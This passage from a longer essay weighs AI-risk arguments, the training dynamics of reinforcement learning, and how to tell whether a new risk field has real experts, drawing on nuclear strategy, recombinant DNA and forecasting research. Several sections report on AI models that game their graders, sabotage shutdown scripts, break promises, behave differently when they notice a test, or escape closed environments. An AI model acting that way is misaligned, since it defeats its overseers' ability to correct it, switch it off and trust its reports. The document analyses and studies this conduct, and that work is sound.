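*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The team checked the framework on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a company has enough computing for 1,000 rounds of practice. If it uses them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If it spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only ten times, while working out what the grader rewards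 can still earn one 1,000 times.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, had suggested the same. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking prevail, however unlikely it is at the start. This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned something too narrow. Apollo Research says the debate has so far consisted mostly of qualitative arguments, and the new framework gives both sides something to measure.

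### Principals and agents

Economists have long studied what happens when one person (the agent) works for another (the principal) but knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. This work seems to apply to AI systems that act for people. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, and some of the systems end up seeking influence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that nothing in the principal-agent literature showed that smarter agents cause bigger losses.

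In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson checked Christiano's story against that literature. They concluded that the literature did not contradict the story but provided little information about it. Economists usually measure the damage from principal-agent problems as an agency rent, which is what the agent earns beyond what the job would pay if the principal could see everything.

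Cleverness can raise or lower this rent. Suppose hard work costs a manager the equivalent of $10,000 and raises a project's chance of success from 40% to 80%. The owner sees only whether the project succeeded. The bonus for success must then be at least $25,000, because a 40-point improvement in the odds has to be worth $10,000 to the manager. With that bonus, a manager who works hard earns $20,000 on average, of which $10,000 is rent. If a cleverer manager finds the work half as costly, the rent falls to $5,000. But if the work still costs $10,000 and the cleverer manager can make a neglected project look successful 60% of the time, the bonus has to rise to $50,000 and the rent rises to $30,000.

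The manager cannot steal the company in either case, because the model allows only two actions and the owner knows about both. Carlier and Davidson found that this sort of limit was typical. Economists rarely model a weak principal with a much more capable agent, they usually assume that someone will enforce the contract, and their results often change when a detail of the model changes. An economist who has spent a career on executive pay therefore cannot use that work to show whether people would keep control of a superintelligence.

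Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, borrowed a narrower idea and learned more from it. Economists widely accept that no contract can cover every situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to the instructions a designer gives an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its way, and the robot knocks it over because its instructions don't mention vases. A human worker's contract probably doesn't mention them either, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing what customers, colleagues and courts would think. Instructions to an AI system therefore have gaps like those in contracts, but the system may lack the understanding that people use to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers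 need to build systems that can learn and apply human norms.

The vase is a weaker example now that any language model could explain why one shouldn't break it. But being able to explain a norm does not guarantee following it, as the late version of o3 showed with its promise. That experiment also bears on the biggest difference between employees and AI systems. An employee wants money before taking the job, and the employer offers some in exchange for work, whereas reward in training changes what the system tends to do. But a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards, and to do it, behaves much more like a salesman on commission, so the economics of incentives may fit it fairly well.

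A common objection compares AI systems to companies, which are more capable than any individual and do not share all our goals. Yet companies have not disempowered humanity, partly because people can watch them and take their business elsewhere. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists this among the counterarguments to the claim that competent AI systems with the wrong goals would take over. One commenter on the list replied that keeping an organisation in check becomes harder as it invests more in finding loopholes, and that AI could supply enormous amounts of that effort. Companies also consist of people, who can leak documents, refuse orders or resign, and this safeguard weakens as AI takes over the work.

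### The drive to dominate

Sceptics also borrow intuitions from other fields. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not include a desire to dominate. That desire evolved in social animals like us, whose rank affected their chances of survival and reproduction. They concluded that AI, which has no such history, will not want to take over unless somebody builds that desire in.

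The first half of this intuition holds up in the field it came from. Hens have a strict pecking order, so a drive for rank doesn't require much intelligence. AI Impacts makes a similar point about power between species, noting that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them. The mechanism is harder to carry over to AI. A language model did not evolve in a troop of primates, but it learned from an enormous quantity of text written by humans, much of it about ambition, rivalry and revenge. It could pick up something like a drive for power by imitation, without anyone intending it.

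A more serious reply is that the danger never depended on a drive to dominate, because almost any goal would give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, an example of what is called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun and Zador in a public exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If there is a 1% chance that the person will interfere, the robot succeeds 99% of the time without pressing the button and 100% of the time if it presses it. The best plan is therefore to press it, even though the robot has no fear of death and no interest in power.

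LeCun answered that a competent designer would add a penalty for such behaviour, and could keep adding penalties as new problems appeared. In Russell's example, any penalty worth more than one hundredth of a cup of coffee is enough, so LeCun is right that this robot is easy to fix. But he has switched from claiming that AI would have no reason to resist to claiming that its designers would notice and correct the problem in time, and knowledge about primates does not help to assess the second claim.

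Some direct evidence came in 2025, when Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that several language models had sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could continue a set of tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment with instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of the tasks, and the models complied. Both results fit Russell's reasoning better than a survival instinct, because the models resisted shutdown only when it interfered with the job, and not when allowing it was part of the job. The results also give LeCun some support, since a clearer instruction was enough to end the resistance.

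In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for *Noema* magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use ecology to answer the second-species argument. That argument holds that humans dominate other animals because we are cleverer, and that a cleverer AI would dominate us in the same way. They reply that nature has no such hierarchy, and that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI does none of these to us. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. They therefore expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, to be far more likely than competition.

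None of the four is an ecologist; they work in computer science, mathematics and neuroscience. An ecologist could point out that mutualism is common in nature, but so are predation and parasitism, and a parasite depends on its host completely. Dependence does not ensure good treatment either. People rely on chickens for food, so there are billions of chickens, with no say in how they live. An AI that needed people might keep us alive on similar terms. That would still be a catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense, since his fifth premise concerns humans losing power rather than dying out.

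One of the essay's own examples can be used against it. The essay points out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period altered the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction, and that many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the more intelligent species always wins, but it also shows that one form of life can destroy others as a side effect, without hostility or a drive to dominate.

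The essay is more persuasive where it doesn't rely on ecology. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI might decide to get rid of people if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. They think this is a long way off, and that each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Economists and engineers can measure how much of that supply chain still needs human workers, and how quickly the share is falling. A senator would learn more from those figures than from comparisons with plants, and could use them to judge when the essay's reassurance would soon no longer hold.

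### How much weight an analogy deserves

An analogy needs very little support as a source of hypotheses, provided that somebody can test them. The analogy with evolution gave researchers a reason to look for unintended goals, and they found some, though not quite the kind people had expected from it.

An analogy should change a probability estimate much less than people usually let it. If you start at 50% on whether a training process will produce goals its designers did not want, and treat evolution as one relevant case in which something similar happened, the rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from very few cases, gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 67%. But that assumes evolution and AI training are the same kind of process. If you think there is only a 20% chance that they are similar enough, your estimate rises only to 0.2 × 67 + 0.8 × 50, or about 53%. If someone then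 points out that breeders selected dogs for friendliness and got friendly dogs, there is one case on each side, and the formula gives 50% again. People usually choose the analogy they offer from many possible ones, so it is worth spending a few minutes looking for the one an opponent would choose.

An analogy that passes the check on mechanism should shift an estimate further, perhaps by ten points or more, but hardly at all once there is direct evidence on the same question. Someone who raises their estimate because of the o3 results and then again because of the analogy to evolution has probably counted the same consideration twice.

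An analogy can prove something only by supplying a counterexample. Humans show that a mind need not want whatever the process that shaped it selected for, and hens show that a creature need not be intelligent to seek dominance. Neither example proves anything about what a particular AI system will do.

For superintelligence, even the direct evidence is partly an analogy, because the models in these experiments are far less capable than the systems people fear. The analogy from o3 to such a system should go through the same test. It is stronger than the analogy from evolution, since future systems may well come out of similar training, in which case the mechanism would be the same. It is weakest at the fourth step. Højmark and colleagues could catch o3 breaking its promise because they had designed the situation and could read what the model did, and they report that some models already recognise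 such tests and adjust their answers.

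## Judging whether a new risk field has produced experts

Few people can rerun an experiment on o3, so most will rely on those who study AI risk full time. That is sensible only if people in the field have learned things that outsiders have not. A field can acquire journals, funders and its own vocabulary long before its members have learned such things, and in some fields they never learn them.

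### How a risk field forms

The first people to study a new danger come from older fields and bring their methods with them. After a few years they share a vocabulary, which speeds up their work and shows who belongs to the field. Funders pay for research jobs, and journals and conferences follow. Somebody then has to decide who gets the jobs, whose papers get published and whom a legislature should invite. Sometimes the members also find tests that can prove one of them wrong, but a field can become well funded and well known without such tests.

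The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to keep authority and money for themselves. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he gives the example of John Tyndall, who ran the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall stressed that science rests on observation when he competed with the clergy. He also competed with engineers, many of them self-taught, who had built steam engines and telegraphs in their workshops. Observation gave him no advantage over them, so he stressed theory instead. Gieryn concludes that no fixed set of features distinguishes science from non-science, and that scientists redraw the boundary to suit each dispute.

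Michael Jordan was doing boundary-work when he said that many young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers", but he could still be right. The US National Science Foundation funds physicists and refuses psychics, which suits the physicists but is also a good decision. We need a test to find out whether the people inside a boundary know more than those outside. Tyndall backed one in the 1870s, when the British government still called national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague. He wanted the country to pray for the patients of one hospital so that someone could compare death rates before and after, but nobody ever ran the experiment.

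### Terrorism studies

Stampnitzky's *Disciplining Terror* describes how, by the end of the 1970s, hijackings, bombings and kidnappings had become a single problem with its own community of experts. When two men hijacked an American airliner in August 1961, officials treated it as a crime, and hardly anyone at the time called such acts terrorism. The experts who later emerged gained a public hearing but never controlled who could join them. Self-proclaimed experts kept appearing on the evening news, before Congress and at the scholars' own conferences.

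Terrorism researchers could not agree on what they were studying. A 1988 survey found more than 100 definitions of terrorism in use among them. Stampnitzky traces this to the moral judgement in the word. Calling violence terrorism condemns it, so every attempt at a neutral definition becomes political. The lack of a shared definition also makes it hard to prove a prediction wrong. If one researcher predicts that terrorism will increase and another predicts that it will fall, they can count different acts over the same decade and both claim to have been right.

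Money made the problems in terrorism research worse. The security researcher Mia Bloom estimates that about 25 academics called themselves terrorism experts before the attacks of September 2001, according to Washington Monthly's *Colleges hoping to launch terrorism studies programs struggle to find qualified professors* (2016). Universities then rushed to fill new posts, although few candidates had studied Islamic extremism, and Bloom thinks nobody can be an expert on jihad without Arabic. In *The Stagnation in Terrorism Research* (2014), Sageman blames laymen who controlled the funding and set the questions, and media experts with no scientific training who explained each attack to the public. Stampnitzky notes in *Disciplining an Unruly Field* that participants called the field a failure even as its funding and publications grew rapidly.

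Stricter admission to the field might not have helped much. Youngman (2018), in *Building terrorism studies as an interdisciplinary space*, accepts that a separate discipline would solve some of these problems, but prefers to keep the field open to people from many disciplines. A strict gatekeeper in 2002 could have kept out the charlatans, but might also have kept out an Arabic-speaking historian who had never published on terrorism, since gatekeepers can select only for knowledge they recognise.

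### Nuclear strategists without a nuclear war

In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, employed mathematicians, physicists and social scientists to study nuclear war. Its best-known strategist, Herman Kahn, had trained as a physicist. When military officers said he was unqualified, he would ask, "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?" The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War* takes the line from *The Worlds of Herman Kahn*, by the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi. Kahn was right that experience of bombing Germany did not make anyone an expert on hydrogen bombs. However, he hadn't fought a thermonuclear war either, and he admitted that "everybody is a theorist" in his field.

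Some of the strategists' beliefs could be checked. Weapons tests measured blast and fallout. In the late 1950s many American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon build far more long-range missiles than the United States, and Kahn used this "missile gap" in his arguments. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Neither tests nor photographs could show how two governments would behave once they had started using nuclear weapons.

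*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes rival games that two RAND divisions built in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians reduced politics to quantities that they could enter into tables, while the social scientists had people play governments in detailed, realistic situations. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game. Once, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and an imaginary Middle East then occupied them both. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game, where players who had called for bold policies in the classroom became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

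*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference between the games to realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did. That may be right, but the two games differed in too many other ways to establish it. If a change in the rules can turn restraint into an exchange of hydrogen bombs, neither game is good evidence of what a president would do. The social scientists complained that the mathematicians' game still relied on human judgement, hidden in the definitions of the variables. In the end, the mathematicians could not find usable numbers for human behaviour, whereas the State Department and several universities adopted the social scientists' game. Its adoption shows that people found it useful, perhaps for good reason, but not that its players behaved as real leaders would.

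With so little to correct them, nuclear strategists came to judge ideas by how well they fitted together. The scholar Carol Cohn, who spent time among them in the mid-1980s, found that they discussed "limited nuclear war" as a logical system. In it, calm leaders knew exactly what had hit them and replied in proportion, although no such war had ever happened. Anyone who brought up human suffering sounded like an amateur. The strategists could have made more use of some evidence they did have. *Politically unthinkable* argues that scenarios for nuclear use all neglect the record of real wars and crises involving nuclear states.

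The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the nuclear strategists were experts. It did refute the novelist C. P. Snow, who declared in 1960 that without drastic disarmament a nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty". Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling recalling this in his Nobel lecture, where he also wondered whether the long peace was an achievement or good fortune. If the risk of nuclear war has been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of getting through those 77 years without one is about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 93%. So the 77 years of peace favour the lower estimate by only two to one, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

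### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying tumour virus genes might escape a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the experiments that seemed most dangerous, including those with animal tumour viruses, as Time's *Doomsday* recounts. The following February they met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume.

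The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists 153 participants, including sixteen journalists and four lawyers. Nearly all the rest were molecular biologists, and nobody represented ecology or epidemiology. One critic quoted in Time compared them to arsonists who had set up their own fire brigade. The biologists knew how to splice a gene into a bacterium, but most had never studied infection, so by Ballantyne's definition they were trespassing when they judged whether that bacterium could settle in a human gut, cause disease and spread.

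The participants agreed on precautions that increased with the apparent danger, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Many expected to have such a strain within weeks, but Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama took more than a year to produce one that regulators would accept. The molecular biologists had misjudged even a problem close to their own work.

The larger question turned out to be testable. When volunteers in Britain swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, it disappeared from their guts within days. Specialists in infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of the US National Institutes of Health, then put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave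 the bacteria to mice. The test was severe because polyoma infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies that are easy to detect. The bacteria did not infect the mice. In some related experiments that used a bacterial virus to carry the DNA, a few mice became infected, but the material was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

By the early 1980s the US government had lifted most of its restrictions. The scientists who had been unworried in 1974 had no better evidence at the time than those who were worried, so this outcome does not show that they were the real experts. The people who ran the tests settled the matter. But the government lifted restrictions on more than the tests had covered. The tests showed that one weakened bacterium was hard to make dangerous by accident, which is little evidence about a hardier microbe or about someone trying to make a weapon. Biotechnology companies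 were also eager to start, and some uncertainty remained when the rules were lifted.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* helps explain why this worked. It finds that societies manage risks better when the mechanism of harm is familiar, even if the technology is new, and when the risk comes from research rather than a product in general use. Recombinant DNA met both conditions. Doctors had studied bacterial infection for a century, and in 1975 a few hundred laboratories did all the work.

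### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Some might also copy themselves, and he warned that these could consume the living world if they escaped. He called this the "grey goo" problem.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the molecule-assembling machines Eric Drexler proposed were impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, so a machine would need many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that he had never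 proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble complicated molecules inside every cell. When *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them in December 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, but would guide molecules into place mechanically. Smalley also accused Drexler of scaring children.

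Smalley and Drexler each had part of the relevant expertise. Smalley had made new molecules, while Drexler had worked out designs in far more detail than his critics had studied. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a microscope to pick up a single molecule of carbon monoxide and bond it to an iron atom, which showed that a reaction could be controlled mechanically on a very cold surface. Drexler's designs required this kind of control to work billions of times, quickly and with hardly any errors. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds or error rates of such systems, and recommended funding experiments that would link the designs to physical results.

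Little of that work followed. Most public money for nanotechnology went to new materials and electronics, and people who worked on those had good reason to treat Drexler as outside their field, since grey goo was bad publicity. So the argument faded before an experiment could settle it. Drexler did change his mind about one danger in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not require machines that copy themselves, which made an accidental escape much easier to avoid. A careful thinker can correct an argument this way without an experiment. But experts on grey goo knew only what would follow if Drexler was right that molecular manufacturing was feasible, and nobody had found out whether he was.

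### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody could yet make one, and the scientists said researchers should not do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

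The argument about mirror bacteria rests on known mechanisms. Immune cells recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and they cut up the invaders' proteins to show the fragments to other immune cells. The enzymes that do the cutting fit ordinary proteins, so they work poorly on mirror ones. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. The bacterium would have trouble eating because most of its food would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them.

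Several of the scientists who warned about mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards making them and gave that work up. They assessed the danger with immunologists such as Ruslan Medzhitov and Yasmine Belkaid, the evolutionary ecologist Deepa Agashe and the plant scientist Jonathan Jones. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning, so that other specialists could look for mistakes in the parts they understood. At Asilomar, hardly anyone could check the epidemiology, although nearly everyone could check the genetics.

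Researchers can test much of the case about mirror bacteria without making one. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or measure how fast ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. In a 1993 experiment, a mirror-image protein provoked no detectable antibodies in animals under conditions where the natural version did. But a single protein is much simpler than a living cell, and nobody can safely test whether a mirror bacterium would spread through a forest.

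The warning has had an effect unusually early. Scientists discussed it at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. As of 2026, no mirror bacterium exists, and few scientists defend building one. The dispute is now about how far research toward one should go. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists fear that banning tools such as a mirror ribosome, the machinery for making mirror proteins, would do more harm than good. This is partly boundary-work, since both sides want to decide which experiments count as mirror life, but they are arguing about steps that other biologists can examine.

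### Where AI safety came from

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces worry about uncontrollable machines back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. For a long time, few computer scientists worked on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, co-founded an institute in 2000 that later devoted itself to the problem, and his online essays drew a community of readers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. More machine-learning researchers then began working on it, and in 2016 several published a list of problems that people could study in existing systems.

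Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace the foundations of the AI safety community to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They describe how the community both recruits members and produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A typical recruit might be a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company on the community's advice and spends her evenings on its forums. Funding also grew quickly. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made large grants, but it closed in under a year when his exchange went bankrupt.

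These facts make agreement within the community weaker evidence that its views are right, because people who entered the field the same way after reading the same book will tend to agree whether or not the book is right. They do not show that the community is wrong, just as learning about climate change from a campus group does not make what a student learned false. Who chooses to enter the field also affects surveys of its members. Prizes call for similar caution, since judges can reward only work that persuades them. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, which suggests that some people in the field do defer.

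Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism. Researchers who worried about extinction built their own institutions outside the universities, which freed them from some of the burdens of academic life but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Readers of a forum can find an error within hours, while a journal would take a year. But they will find only the errors they know how to recognise, so if few economists read the forum, a bad growth model may go uncorrected for a long time.

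People also disagree about what the field covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that many people in the field talk as if it were narrower, covering only catastrophes from future systems, for instance, but they think the simple view would be better. On the simple view, someone who studies biased hiring software belongs to the field, and a sceptic about extinction may be among its experts. Almost everyone in the field as narrowly defined is worried, because being worried is nearly a requirement for joining it.

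### The Karlsruhe review and the replies to it

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed research on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 188 different papers and kept 81. Many of these defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness and assumed that such states would appear as systems improved, although philosophers have disputed this for decades. Many moved from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence" without defining the latter. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, investment or politics that any such system would depend on. The reviewers conclude that the predicted catastrophes are speculative and that policymakers need not prioritize them.

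Their complaint about missing conditions is strong. Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on how governments would respond to a disaster, and a literature that ignores governments cannot help assess it. The complaint about consciousness is fair to the papers it describes, but the main argument for concern does not require a conscious machine, since Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch without being conscious.

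Bareis and colleagues also object to the many papers that calculate probabilities and dates, because numbers make an author look like an expert who can compute the future. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a figure such as 5% is often based on a hunch. But numbers can also make an author's mistakes easier to see. Snow said "within the decade", and by 1970 he was clearly wrong, whereas a vague warning of grave danger would not have been disproved. This works only if the deadline is close enough for the author to be held to it. One paper in the review argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, which is probably too far away for its author ever to be held to the prediction.

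The reviewers' search method matters even more. They looked for papers that mentioned existential risk, catastrophic risk, human extinction or uncontrollable AI. This search could miss a team that measures whether a model cheats on its tests, because the team may use none of these phrases and may publish on a company's website or at a conference. The reviewers acknowledge that their databases miss some of the field's work and some of its critics. They chose those databases because they expected strict journals to guarantee good arguments, and were dismayed by what they found. Their experience is a warning that peer review does not make a field sound. The review is good evidence about one part of the literature up to 2024, but poor evidence about the experiments of the past two years.

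The reviewers also wrongly say that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, when he has attacked that agenda loudly and in print. Their conclusion also goes further than their evidence. If the arguments for a danger in 81 papers are bad, those papers give us little reason to believe in it, but we should still think it about as likely as we did before reading them.

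In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain responded to reading about existential risk from AI. It made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the common criticism that talk of extinction draws public attention away from the harm AI does today. The finding doesn't show whether such talk diverts research grants or legislators' time, which are more limited.

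### What AI safety researchers can now find out

The strongest reply to the charge of speculation is that evidence can now show some of the researchers' claims to be wrong. The rerun of Palisade's shutdown experiment weakened the case for treating the first result as proof of a survival instinct, and the o3 results weakened arguments that relied on the comparison with evolution. Disclosed incidents add evidence that no laboratory test can supply, because they involve real targets and situations that nobody designed.

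| Claim | What researchers can do now | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Training can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval | Compare versions from different stages of training | Whether much more capable systems will do the same |
| Models resist being switched off | Change the instructions and run the test again | What a system would do if it could prevent the shutdown and knew it was not in a test |
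| Agents can break out of closed environments | Study the logs of an incident and try to repeat it | How far a much larger group could get before anyone noticed |
| Governments would fail to react in time | Study responses to smaller incidents | How they would respond to a far larger disaster |
| People would permanently lose control of a superintelligence | Test some of the steps that might lead there | Whether it would happen |

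In the RAND games, players who felt the situation was real behaved differently from players who were just moving numbers around, and a model that recognises a test may also behave differently from one that does not. Researchers can partly deal with this by making tests more realistic and measuring how often models notice them, but they then have to show that a model that doesn't mention the test hasn't noticed it.

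Incidents have a different weakness because the company involved usually holds the logs and decides what to publish. In civil aviation and nuclear power, investigators track even small failures closely, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits this with much of both industries' safety record. Investigators learn most from small failures when the next system resembles the last, but AI companies replace their systems every few months. The same article lists as hardest for societies to manage the risks that arise in a newly discovered way, depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, or come from broad capabilities that nobody can define well. Unlike the risks of recombinant DNA, which had hardly any of these features, loss of control over AI has all three.

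AI safety has begun to produce experts on how present models behave, much as microbiology produced experts after Asilomar. On whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, people in the field are in a position closer to Kahn's. They are worth hearing because they have thought about the question longer than most people and know the arguments better, but nothing has yet happened that could show which of them have good judgment. The same person may be in both positions during a single interview.

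### Signs of knowledge and signs of standing

An easy way to test whether a field has produced experts is to ask its members and intelligent outsiders to predict the results of a set of experiments before a team runs them. With twenty experiments that each have two possible outcomes, someone guessing at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting sixteen or more right, so a member who does that well probably knows something. If outsiders do just as well after an afternoon's reading, the field has added little to what they could work out for themselves.

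Other signs take more digging, but a legislator's staff could look for most of them:

- Members can name a claim that many of them held and gave up, and the result that changed their minds.
- People who disagree about the danger agree beforehand on what an experiment would show.
- Specialists from neighbouring fields have gone through the parts they understand, and the members changed something as a result.
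- Members report failures and null results, including ones that embarrass their funders.
- They distinguish what they have measured from what they have inferred, without being pressed.

None of these signs is conclusive. A field's members might give up a claim because it has gone out of fashion, for instance, so it matters whether they can name the result that changed their minds.

Budgets, journals, job titles and invitations to testify show only that other people take a field seriously. Terrorism studies had plenty of them. A specialised vocabulary is no better evidence of expertise, since the strategists Cohn met had a well-developed one for a kind of war that had never taken place. Consensus deserves little weight if people who disagree tend to leave or never join. It is also a bad sign when members respond to an outsider's objection by asking about her credentials when they could have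 pointed to a result. Kahn's question to the generals did not show whether he knew any more about nuclear war than they did.

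## Checking forecasting records

Besides the results of their own experiments, people who study AI risk forecast when AI will pass a certain test, what governments will do about it and how likely a catastrophe is this century. A senator could look at how often such forecasts have come true instead of at the forecasters' titles and funding.

Philip Tetlock did more than anyone to make checking forecasting records a serious way of judging experts. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. He wondered what people meant by an expert. He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

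The forecasters typically gave probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same. They did little better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming the recent trend would continue. Specialists in a region were no more accurate than well-read people from other specialties. They did beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so some knowledge helped, but beyond a modest amount, more knowledge added little. Forecasters who got the most media attention tended to do worse than the others.

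### How to score a forecast

Tetlock and most later researchers use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Some researchers add together the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Others use the Brier Index, which puts the scores on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100% and constant coin-flip guesses earn 50%, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains.

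Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Forecasters also need more than calibration to score well. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. If another says 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, she is equally well calibrated but scores 0.17, because she can tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

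A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011, and Tetlock's team called the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they stayed accurate in later years. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, and found that measured intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. A good record is therefore decent evidence that a person's next answer to a similar question will be accurate. The tournament is weaker evidence that generalists beat specialists, because its questions ranged so widely that few people could have been specialists on more than a handful.

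### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament between June and October 2022 that tried to work around these problems.

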